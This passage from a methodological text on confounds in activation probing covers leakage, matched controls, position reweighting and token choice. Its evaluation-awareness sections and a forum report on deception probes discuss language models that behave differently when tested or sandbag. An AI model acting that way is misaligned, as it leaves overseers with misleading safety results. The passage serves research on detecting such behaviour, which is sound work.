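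Removing a confound can also put information about the label into the features, which nonlinear probes can then use. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) tested the case where the confound equals the label on ten standard machine-learning datasets. After the removal, linear models lost accuracy, as expected, but multilayer perceptrons gained accuracy on seven of the ten. In one example, a small decision tree predicted whether a bank's customers would open a deposit account, and its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When Hamdan and colleagues first shuffled the features, so that they contained no information about the customers, it still rose from 0.48 to 0.99, because the removal had added the label information.

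Hamdan and colleagues identify limited precision as one cause of leakage. Suppose a feature takes only whole numbers and averages 2.3 in one group and 2.6 in the other. After each group's mean is subtracted, the values are whole numbers minus 2.3 in the first group and whole numbers minus 2.6 in the second, so the decimals reveal the group. A researcher who trains an MLP probe on residuals should repeat the analysis with shuffled activations and check that the probe scores at chance. A chance score is evidence against leakage but doesn't rule it out, because Hamdan and colleagues also built a case of leakage that simple shuffling missed.

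Residualising may also lower probe performance by damaging the activations in general. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) removes whatever context-free word vectors can predict about a model's activations, then runs two comparisons. The first removes a random part of the activation space that accounts for the same share of the variance, to test whether any removal of that size has the same effect. The second repeats the original removal with the word vectors assigned to the wrong items. Both comparisons would have been informative in the reasoning study, although neither could have separated the benchmark from the label.

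Only items on which the label and the confound disagree can separate the target property from text type. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* had a similar problem with a probe for whether a model answers correctly. If a test set contains easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff and other questions about later events, the questions the model answers correctly are nearly the same as the early ones. The study added obscure questions about early events, which the model often gets wrong, and then tested the probe on early questions only. If the probe is more accurate on these than always guessing the more common label, the date can't explain the difference.

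For the reasoning study, this would mean writing abductive questions in LogiQA's format or comparing kinds of question within LogiQA, both of which Sahoo and colleagues recommend for future work. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) compares regression with dropping items until the confound and the label are balanced. Dropping items would not have worked here, because no subset of the 750 questions is balanced. Hamdan and colleagues warn that even where this method is possible, it can raise the test score by discarding the items that are hardest to classify.

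### Steering compared with random directions

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the separation affects what the model does. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. They used the difference between two kinds' mean activations and applied it at layer 32 to problems that the model had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them. With 20 random directions of the same length, it solved 31.7% on average. If five of the 20 did at least as well as the real direction, the p-value is

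(5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286.

Without the random directions, solving 40% of previously failed problems would have looked like a success for steering. But the test used at most 15 problems, so the gap between the real and random directions is little more than one problem, and an experiment this small would miss a moderate effect. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, since a model could switch from deduction to abduction and still get the answer wrong. Sahoo and colleagues do report that the real and random directions changed the apparent kind of reasoning about equally often.

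They also compared the model's written answers with short descriptions of each kind of reasoning. The closest description matched the label 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they take this as a sign that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. With several hundred answers, the gap is probably too large to be chance, but it could still come from the benchmarks' different subjects, so it is weak evidence for or against a uniform strategy.

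### The evaluation-awareness dispute

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for real. If models behave better when they detect a test, safety test results will be misleading. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this ability in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

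Their preferred probe came from 203 training entries built from questions such as whether the model was aware that it was being evaluated. The answer was yes in one version and no in the other, and the probe was the difference in mean activation between the two answers. They tested it on both test and deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and compared it with three baselines.

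| What produced the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation awareness and doesn't simply exploit spurious correlations. The baselines are good evidence that neither length nor special characters fully explains the probe's performance, but they don't rule out format, because a multiple-choice question can be of ordinary length. The strongest text classifier one can build, which Braun requires when two sets of items define the property, would have been a much harder baseline to beat. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of 80 layers by its score on this dataset, so its score of 0.816 is probably a little too high.

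Nguyen and colleagues' training pairs differ only in the answer, so the probe can't have learned the format of benchmarks from them. But the test prompts do differ in format, and a direction found on matched pairs can still respond to format. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the prompts their probe labelled as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it mislabelled some ordinary requests that resembled benchmark maths problems. The probe also labelled as tests 94.2% of the prompts in one sandbagging evaluation and all those in another about insider trading. They suggest that such evaluations look artificial to the model, but the probe could have been responding to their layout.

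*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested the format explanation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a factorial design, meaning that it included every combination of context and format.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Free form** | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | Chat requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations |

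DeepSeek-V3 sorted the chat requests by the benchmark they could fit, then rewrote the suitable ones, for example as questions with four options. Its instructions were to keep the task and not to mention a test. Some rewrites included the answer. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe labelled as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%, so leaving them in would have understated the effect of format.

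A standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and chat requests of matched length, labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation. It also labelled 94.5% of the chat requests rewritten in the benchmark template as evaluation, but none of the free-form text in either context. Rewriting the chat requests in a formal, academic tone while keeping them free-form had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template and not the tone. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of context and format, labelled 98.5% of the benchmark questions and all of the dialogue lines as evaluation, but only 7.2% of the requests rewritten in the template and none of the original chat requests.

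### What each comparison isolates

With all four cells, a researcher can estimate the effect of context within each format and of format within each context. The values below are percentage-point differences in the share that each probe labelled as evaluation.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions − rewritten requests | Context, in benchmark format | 4.3 | 91.3 |
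| Dialogue lines − chat requests | Context, in free form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Benchmark questions − dialogue lines | Format, in evaluation | 98.8 | −1.5 |
| Rewritten requests − chat requests | Format, in deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Context effect in benchmark format − context effect in free form | Interaction | 4.3 | −8.7 |

Studies usually compare only benchmark questions with chat requests. The two differ by 98.8 points on the standard probe and 98.5 on the four-cell probe, so this comparison alone could not distinguish the probes, even though one of them depends almost entirely on format.

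The interaction measures how much the effect of context depends on format. If a probe had a context effect of 80 points in benchmark format and none in free form, the average of 40 would describe neither format. Percentages close to 0 or 100 are a poor basis for this calculation. The standard probe labelled no free-form text as evaluation, but it may still have given the dialogue lines higher scores than the chat requests, all below the threshold. The average raw score in each cell would show whether it did.

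The context comparisons also depend on the examples in each cell. An opening line from MuTual, which the paper calls an approximation, no longer has the question that made it a test item. It may contain nothing that suggests a test, so the standard probe may have been right to label none of these lines as evaluation. In the opposite cell, a request rewritten as a four-option question does look like an exam, and a model could reasonably treat it as one. Format is therefore a confound for the claim that the model detects tests whatever they look like, but it is part of the model's evidence if the claim is only that the model represents whether it is being tested.

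The evaluation and deployment texts also come from different sources. The four-cell probe could have learned to distinguish MuTual and the benchmarks from ShareGPT requests, rather than to detect tests in general. Its test items came from the same sources as its training items, so its results on them can't rule this out. Neither probe labelled any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing safety, as evaluation. This hints at the same problem, since a probe that detected tests in general should probably have labelled some of them as evaluation, but it isn't conclusive because a harmful request can look like one from a real user. Training on some sources and testing on others within each cell would be more informative.

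Nguyen and colleagues' results support the claim that a direction derived without any contrast in format separates test from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct better than length or special characters do. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* supports the claim that a probe trained on benchmark questions and chat requests mostly detects the benchmark format, so its accuracy is not evidence of evaluation awareness. The paper explicitly does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent. It also doesn't show that the same is true of the 2025 probe, because it used a smaller model and a different training contrast. Running the 2025 probe on the rewritten requests would test whether it detects format.

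Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 matched training pairs, in which the user is described as real in one text and as an AI evaluator in the other. They report an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models. But their test compares WildChat, a set of real conversations, with MASK, an honesty benchmark, so the two classes still differ in text type.

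Heidari and colleagues also ran an analysis within MASK alone, which holds the source fixed. The probe's score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to write that it was being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for a random direction. The models seldom wrote such statements, so there was little to predict. Steering provides better evidence, because pushing activations towards the evaluation side of the direction made these statements more common, though the size of the increase varied widely between models.

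### Same document or same topic

Researchers often match topics to avoid these problems, but the matched texts can still differ in type. In the hedging study, the control for a sentence in the inspection report might come from a newspaper article about the same bridge. The article has a headline, short paragraphs, quotations and a general readership, and the report has none of these. A probe that separates the two may still have learned to tell reports from news.

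A separator from the same report, such as the full stop after "The crew left at noon.", shares the target's text type, so subtracting the means largely cancels the text type's contribution. The researcher doesn't have to know what the text type consists of, which is an advantage over residualising, which leaves any unlisted feature in the activations. The newspaper control is weak because of its source, not because of its matched content. An edited copy of the report would also keep the text type, as long as the editor leaves the layout and style alone.

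A single document can contain several text types. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues had to split their model's responses into chunks because one response could move from explanation to code. An inspection report may include a checklist, a table and a quoted email. If the target is in running prose, its control spans should also come from running prose.

Separators from the same document also can't serve as negative examples when the property belongs to the whole document. Every full stop in a GSM8K problem is inside a test question, and every full stop in a LogiQA problem is inside a deductive question. High probe scores at those full stops could equally reflect the format or the property. The controls therefore have to come from other documents, and the researcher has to find or write examples of the property in more than one text type.

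## Matching position and length

Two spans in the same document can't share a position. In a left-to-right model, an activation at token 900 can draw on 900 tokens of text, while one at token 10 can draw on only 10. Many of the features researchers study also tend to occur at particular points in a text. If the hedges in inspection reports cluster in the conclusions, a probe can find many of them by detecting conclusions rather than hedging.

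Length causes a similar problem. An average over 20 tokens usually varies less than an average over two, regardless of their content, so a probe may be able to distinguish long spans from short ones.

### Four measurements

Suppose a hedge starts at token 800 of a 1,000-token report, 20 tokens after the heading "Summary". A possible control also starts at token 800, but in a 4,000-token report whose summary begins at token 3,700.

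| Measurement | Calculation | Target | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Index of the first token | 800 | 800 |
| Relative position | Index divided by document length | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Distance from a landmark | Index minus the index of the heading | 20 | −2,900 |
| Span length | Tokens in the span | 2 | 2 |

This pair matches on absolute position and span length, but the control comes long before the summary. Matching both absolute and relative position requires documents of equal length. Few collections are large enough to match spans on all four measurements, so the researcher has to decide which of them could most plausibly explain the result.

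Matching absolute position controls for how much text the model has already processed. Relative position can affect the activations only through cues such as "in conclusion", because a left-to-right model has no direct information about how much text is still to come. Matching on a landmark is therefore often better when one exists. When a probe reads the last token of a prompt, prompt length and absolute position are equal.

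### Randomising, pairing, stratifying and reweighting

Researchers who write their own text can avoid the problem by randomising position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) used lists of 20 sentences, each placing an object in a lettered box, and probed the activation at the letter. The order of the objects changed between prompts, so an object's place in the list gave no information about its identity. A separate probe predicted an object's place in the list. In the hedging study, a researcher could insert the hedged sentence at a random point in each report.

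With existing text, the strictest remedy is to pair each target with its own control.

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 10 tokens.
2. For each target, list the unused controls within that distance of its position.
3. Take the target with the fewest candidates and draw one of them at random.
4. Remove that control from the other lists and repeat.
5. Drop any target without a partner, and report how many there were.

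Starting with the hardest target prevents an easier one from using up its only possible partner.

Stratifying relaxes the requirement from individual pairs to groups.

1. Divide the positions into bins.
2. In each bin, draw equal numbers of targets and controls.
3. Train a classifier on position alone to check how much difference remains inside the bins.

If this discards too much data, the researcher can keep every span, calculate a separate AUROC in each bin and average the results.

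Reweighting also keeps every control, but makes some count more than others.

1. Divide the positions into bins.
2. Give each control the weight w = (share of targets in its bin) / (share of controls in its bin).
3. Apply the weights wherever the controls enter the analysis, including the control mean, the probe's training and the AUROC.

Suppose a hedging study has 100 controls, mostly from the beginnings of documents, while its targets come mostly from the ends.

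| Part of the document | Share of targets | Share of controls | Weight | Mean target score | Mean control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Middle third | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The targets average 3.3 and the unweighted controls average 1.9, a gap of 1.4. With the weights, the control average becomes

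0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 3.1,

and the gap shrinks to 0.2, the same as within each third. Position therefore accounted for six sevenths of the original gap.

The weights also make the estimate less precise, because the 20 controls from the last third now carry 60% of the total weight. A common formula for the effective number of controls is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 100² / 212, or about 47. If the last third had no controls, weighting could not correct the mismatch, and the researcher would have to find controls there, widen the bins or drop the targets in that third.

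The researcher can also take controls from both sides of the target in the same document. For a hedge at token 300, these could be one separator near token 250 and another near token 350. Their average position is about 300, so comparing the hedge with the average of their scores cancels out any effect of position that changes steadily over this range. The researcher should still score the two separators separately to check for leakage from the hedge.

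### Whitespace in mathematics and encyclopedia text

*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* applies reweighting to real data. Its intervention moved activations in the early or late layers 20% of the way towards their average, and the study measured the damage by how much less accurately the model then predicted the token three places ahead. The quantity of interest was

effect = (early damage − late damage on GSM8K) − (early damage − late damage on Wikitext).

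This effect was large when the token to predict was whitespace. But whitespace comes later in GSM8K solutions than in Wikipedia articles. In the Qwen2.5-7B sample, 67% of the GSM8K whitespace tokens were in the second half of their sequence, compared with 48% for Wikitext. This difference in position could therefore have produced the effect.

The study calculated the effect separately for each quarter of the sequence. It then divided relative position into tenths and reweighted the GSM8K tokens to match the Wikitext distribution.

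| Part of the sequence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.422 | 0.612 | 0.351 |
| Second quarter | 0.492 | 0.919 | 0.663 |
| Third quarter | 0.460 | 0.842 | 0.786 |
| Last quarter | 0.431 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Whole sequence, reweighted | 0.447 | 0.791 | 0.626 |

All these values are clearly above zero, so relative position doesn't explain the effect. Without reweighting, a larger sample gave 0.518, 0.822 and 0.716, which suggests that position contributed little, if anything.

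When the effect varies with position, the average depends on which distribution supplies the weights. For Gemma, weighting the four quarters by Wikitext's shares gives about 0.63, while weighting them by GSM8K's shares gives about 0.69. Both averages are valid, but they describe different sets of positions. A probing study usually makes a claim about its targets, so it should reweight the controls to match the targets' distribution.

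The study also measured each token's distance from a fixed phrase. Each solution ends with "The answer is" and a number, usually with a separate whitespace token before the number, so this phrase alone might have produced the effect. The effect was positive inside the phrase and at every distance from it, including 17 or more tokens away. For each comparison, the study also reweighted Wikitext to the same relative positions, which accounted for relative position and distance from the phrase together. Only 42 to 68 whitespace tokens per model were within four tokens of the phrase, and the Qwen estimate for that group is 0.323, with an interval from 0.126 to 0.520.

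### Control tasks based on position

Reweighting removes a difference in position but doesn't show whether a probe would have used that difference. A control task can measure this if its random labels depend on position instead of on words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed two such tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

In one experiment, researchers had a model reason step by step through a question and saved its activation at every token it wrote. They then gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the activation at the end of that prompt with one of the saved ones. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the saved activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the saved activation.

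Earlier work found that activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often. A probe could therefore do fairly well by estimating an activation's position and predicting the usual success rate at that position. Two control tasks test whether the probe does this.

- In the origin control, every activation at a given position gets the same random label, whatever the question. For example, all activations at token 40 might be "recovering" and all those at token 41 "failed". The overall success rate stays about the same as in the real data, and the probe can succeed only by working out the position.
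- In the within-position control, the real labels at token 40 are shuffled among the questions, and likewise at every other token. Each position keeps its exact success rate, but which questions recover there is random. The probe can succeed only by predicting the success rate of each position.

The table gives average AUROCs over 25 tasks, with the probe's selectivity against each control.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
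|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin scores show that a probe can read position from these activations to some extent. The within-position scores show that reading position helps little with the real task, at least on average. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe scored just 0.524.

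The averages also hide a task where position matters a good deal. For LLaMA on multi-step arithmetic, the probe scored 0.879 and its within-position selectivity was 0.180, so the control must have scored about 0.70. Reporting only the 0.879 would have misled readers about how much the probe had found.

A probe can have high within-position selectivity because it detects something other than the property. Shuffling labels among questions also breaks any link between the labels and the question. If some questions are easy and their activations recover the answer at nearly every position, a probe that detects easy questions will have high selectivity. Comparing activations that recover the answer with ones that fail to, within the same question, would remove this explanation, but they would then need to be matched for position again.

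Both controls also use absolute position. Token 100 may be near the end of one solution and near the start of another, so a probe could still rely on how close the model is to writing its answer. Shuffling labels only among tokens at similar distances from the answer would test this.

Another drawback of shuffling each position separately is that it breaks up long runs of the same label, such as those that occur if every token in a hedged sentence counts as hedged. The shuffled labels then change from token to token more often than real labels do. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this by giving each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in their original order. On a task with nested brackets, predicting labels from position alone gives 24.2% accuracy. The control probes averaged within 0.1 percentage points of that, while the real probes reached 100%.

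### Random text of the same length

Adding text before a span can change its activations even if the text is meaningless. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured this for few-shot prompts, which show the model several solved examples before the question. Such examples usually improve accuracy but sometimes reduce it. One explanation for the reduction is that the examples push the activations away from the correct answer. If so, the models whose activations move furthest should benefit least.

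The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the plain ones, so Ovcharov added a control for length.

1. Give the model the question alone and save the activation at the point where it classifies the text.
2. Add the solved examples and measure how far the activation moves, as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. Replace the examples with random text of the same length and measure the movement again.
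4. Subtract the movement with random text from the movement with examples. Ovcharov calls the remainder the content delta.

The table shows four of the 12 models. The last column is the change in accuracy on a news classification task when the prompt includes examples.

| Model | Movement with examples | Movement with random text | Content delta | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
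| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | +23.5 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | +29.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | −2.5 |

Llama and Falcon3 moved by almost the same amount, but random text accounted for 79% of Llama's movement and 31% of Falcon3's. Across all 12 models the share ranged from 11% to 79%, so a researcher can't assume that the effect of length is small or similar across models.

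The control changed the conclusion. Ovcharov reports a correlation of 0.20 between total movement and the benefit from examples, but 0.65 between content delta and benefit. Models whose activations changed more in response to the examples' content therefore tended to benefit more, the opposite of what the original explanation predicts.

This is weaker evidence for a general rule than it looks. The 0.65 is a rank correlation over ten models, and the same calculation for total movement, using the paper's values, gives about 0.41 instead of 0.20. Nine of the ten models rank in the same order on total movement and content delta, so the whole improvement from 0.41 to 0.65 comes from the tenth, Llama.

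The control is clearly informative for Llama, but a small content delta doesn't mean the examples had no effect. When Ovcharov stopped the final token from attending to the examples, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, a gain of about seven of the 204 questions. Accuracy without any examples was 58.3%.

Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from solved examples in syntax and word frequency as well as meaning. Some of the movement may come from the strangeness of the text rather than its length. David and Fomin's ocean fact is a useful alternative because it is ordinary prose. In the hedging study, a researcher could put as much unrelated prose before each control sentence as comes before the hedge.

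### What strict matching costs

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, shows how quickly strict matching can use up a dataset. Nabi tested whether a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B separates reasoning problems from questions that only require recalling a fact, starting with mathematics problems from MATH-500 and short factual questions from PopQA. Prompt length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994, so a high probe score would have been very weak evidence for such a direction.

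Nabi then paired each reasoning problem with a factual question of nearly the same length, which left 20 examples. Each activation had 1,024 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can almost always fit any labels on 20 examples perfectly. Testing the probe would therefore have required held-out examples, and five-fold cross-validation would leave four of them in each fold.

Nabi used a larger pool and a looser match. Adding GSM8K and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, gave 97,477 examples after removing duplicates. Nabi then stratified them into bins 10 tokens wide to produce a balanced set of 400. The AUROC from length alone fell to 0.66, well below 0.994 but still above chance, probably because length still varied within the bins. If the factual questions in the 20-to-29-token bin mostly have 21 tokens and the reasoning problems mostly have 28, length still predicts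 the label even though the bin is balanced. Narrower bins would reduce this problem but discard more examples.

Vocabulary was a more serious confound than length. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, so a classifier using word counts had an AUROC of 0.991 on the matched set, compared with 1.000 for the probe. Nabi therefore limits the claim to these groups of tasks and doesn't present the direction as a general reasoning direction.

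Matching also changes which examples the result describes. PopQA questions are mostly very short and MATH-500 problems are mostly much longer, so matched examples must come from the range where their lengths overlap. A result for unusually long factual questions and unusually short mathematics problems may not hold for typical ones. The length distribution before and after matching is therefore worth reporting, along with the number of examples left.

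### When only long texts reach late positions

Even a large dataset has fewer examples at late positions, and the texts that reach them may be unusual. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) encountered this in *The Value Axis* when they tracked a direction in Qwen3-8B that they interpret as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. The model wrote ten solutions to each of 455 competition mathematics problems, and the researchers averaged the score along this direction in 500-token bands. Solutions with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" generally scored lower than solutions without them.

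Each band included only the solutions long enough to reach it. This controls for length when comparing the two kinds of solution within a band, but it makes trends across bands hard to interpret. Suppose 60 solutions to easy problems score 0.5 throughout and end at token 1,000, while 40 solutions to hard problems score 0.1 throughout and end at token 5,000. The average is 0.34 in the early bands and 0.1 in the later ones, although no solution's score changes.

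A researcher can avoid this by following the same set of solutions from the beginning through the last band. The result then applies only to long solutions, but a change in the average reflects changes within those solutions. When comparing two kinds of solution, the researcher can also hold problem difficulty constant by comparing solutions to the same problem.

Position may also have affected the direction itself. Jiang and colleagues constructed it from conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. They took the first paragraph after the model had discovered the rule and subtracted the mean activation before the dash from the mean activation after it. The two groups of tokens therefore always differ in position. The direction separated them with an AUROC above 0.95 on new rules, but the groups were in the same order there, so position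 could have contributed to that score.

A suitable control would split paragraphs that don't satisfy the rule at the same token and subtract their before-and-after difference from the original difference. But position is a poor explanation for some of the other results. Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and supplied the reply themselves. "Yes" scored higher than "no", although both replies occupy the same place in the text, and the order reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect.

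## Which token to read in the target and the control

Even when a target and a control match in content, position and length, the comparison can be unfair if their activations come from different kinds of token. As with separator controls, the probe may then only be detecting punctuation. This can happen by accident when a script takes the last token of each span. For example, if the hedged sentence is in a bullet point without a full stop and its control is in a paragraph, the script may take a word from the first and a full stop from the second.

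### Ways to read a span

The reading position is the token or set of tokens in a span from which the researcher takes activations. The table shows four common choices for the span "probably safe.", which includes the full stop.

| Method | What the probe scores | Tokens it uses here |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | The activation at the span's final token | The full stop |
| Mean pooling | The average of all the span's activations | All three, equally |
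| Maximum pooling | Every token separately, keeping the highest score | Whichever scores highest |
| Fixed offset from an event | The activation a set number of tokens from a chosen event | "safe", one token after the hedge |

Papers use the same names for slightly different calculations. For mean pooling, for example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and averages the scores, while *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) averages the activations first. Both methods give the same score for a given linear probe, because w · mean(h) = mean(w · h), but they usually give different scores for an MLP.

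Even with a linear probe, taking the maximum across tokens before scoring can give a different result from taking it after. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the maximum across tokens separately for each number in the activation. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe's weights are (1, 1). Each token scores 3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each number first gives (3, 3), which scores 6.

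*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also uses attention pooling, a weighted average over tokens with learned weights. This is convenient for a detector, but it adds a risk to a comparison with control spans, because the weights may be larger for one kind of token in the targets and for another kind in the controls.

### Why a maximum favours longer spans

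Suppose a probe's scores are random and unrelated to hedging. Each target span has 20 tokens, each control span has two, and maximum pooling scores each span by its highest-scoring token. The highest of the 22 scores in a target and its control is equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the target with probability 20/22. The probe therefore has an AUROC of about 0.91.

Scores at neighbouring tokens are usually similar, so the advantage would be smaller in practice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* includes a variant that averages the scores in a sliding window and keeps the highest average. This reduces the influence of any single odd token, but a 20-token span still contains 16 five-token windows, while a five-token span contains only one. The safest remedy is to score the same number of tokens in every span.

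### Last-token reading compared with pooling

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared three reading methods on two concepts. The probe had to separate true from false answers to the same questions for truthfulness, and positive from negative reviews for sentiment. The last two columns show how much the AUROC on held-out text changed when they replaced last-token reading.

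| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum pooling | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

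Last-token reading was significantly better in eight of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Mean pooling performed nearly as well, and its small gains on sentiment were not significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm there because sentiment is expressed throughout the review.

The result for maximum pooling is less informative than it looks, because Sadeghi and Becker estimated the direction from last tokens and then applied it to every token, where activations can have different averages and spreads. For mean pooling, they estimated a new direction from the averaged activations. As they point out, the losses show that a direction fitted at the last token does not carry over to other tokens. A direction fitted on all the tokens might have done better.

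In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which looks for false statements in long model responses, maximum pooling beat probes at a fixed position by 0.068 to 0.218 in AUROC, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. This makes sense if one false sentence is enough for a long response to be labeled false, because that sentence's signal may be faint by the last token and an average would dilute it. But maximum pooling would also benefit if the false responses tended to be longer.

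Other results are mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found that reading the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that mean pooling gave trained probes no advantage over the last token and made their performance less stable.

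The best detection method therefore seems to depend on where the property appears in the text. In a study with control spans, however, reading the same kind of token in both sets matters more than choosing the position with the highest score.

### Template tokens and content tokens

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows how these two aims can conflict. It trained probes to separate short-term from long-term choices in Qwen3. The chat template adds several tokens after the user's text, so the last token of every prompt was the same newline. A probe on that newline reached about 93% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.2% when the probe instead read the last token of the choice, just before the marker that closes the user's turn.

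The study calls this a correction, and it probably was one for building a steering vector. For testing representation, though, the newline has an advantage because it is the same token in every prompt, so its identity can't reveal the label. If long-term choices often end in "years" and short-term ones in "days", a probe on the last token of the choice could gain accuracy just by recognising the word. One could measure how much of the gain came from this by testing the probe on pairs of choices that end in the same word.

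### A deception probe that ranked answers backwards

In one researcher's report on an online forum, the reading position changed the result a great deal. The report isn't peer-reviewed and nobody appears to have replicated it, so its numbers are provisional. The researcher ran responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct through five smaller models and averaged each model's activations over the whole response. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues separated deceptive from honest answers in a sandbagging dataset with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones.

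The role-playing responses were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses were multiple-choice answers with a rigid layout. Averaging over a whole sandbagging response includes all of that layout. In a follow-up with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researcher tested whether the choice of tokens mattered.

1. Train one probe on the average over each whole role-playing response, and another on the average over its last four tokens.
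2. Test each probe on 912 sandbagging responses, reading them in the same way as in training.
3. Replace every sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that gives the same selected answer, and test both probes again.

| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the same original responses, the ranking went from clearly reversed to slightly better than chance. The fixed sentence raised one probe's score and lowered the other's, and these changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). A researcher who tried only one of the two methods could have drawn the opposite conclusion about the fixed format's effect.

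The cause of the reversal is unclear. The fixed sentence removed the layout, but it also removed the reasoning the deception labels depended on. Its last four tokens differ only in the selected answer, so the second probe had little text left to read. The source of each question also predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so any probe could have used the source as a shortcut. The follow-up supports the claim that this result depended on the reading method, but neither method gave a usable deception detector.

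### Swapping a colon for a full stop

A researcher who can't avoid reading different tokens can test whether the difference matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a good example in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes at the last token of a prompt to separate true from false statements, and tested whether the probes' direction changes when the prompt includes an instruction to judge the statement.

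The plain prompt contained only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other prompt put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The directions from the two prompts had mostly low cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. But one prompt ended in a full stop and the other in a colon, so Poulis and colleagues tried two more versions.

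| Prompt | Last token | Similarity to the plain prompt's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Question, statement, "Answer:" | Colon | Mostly low |
| Question, statement, "Answer." | Full stop | Almost the same as with the colon |
| Question, statement | The statement's own full stop | High |

Changing the colon to a full stop made little difference, especially in the later layers, where the truth directions emerge. Punctuation therefore doesn't explain the shift.

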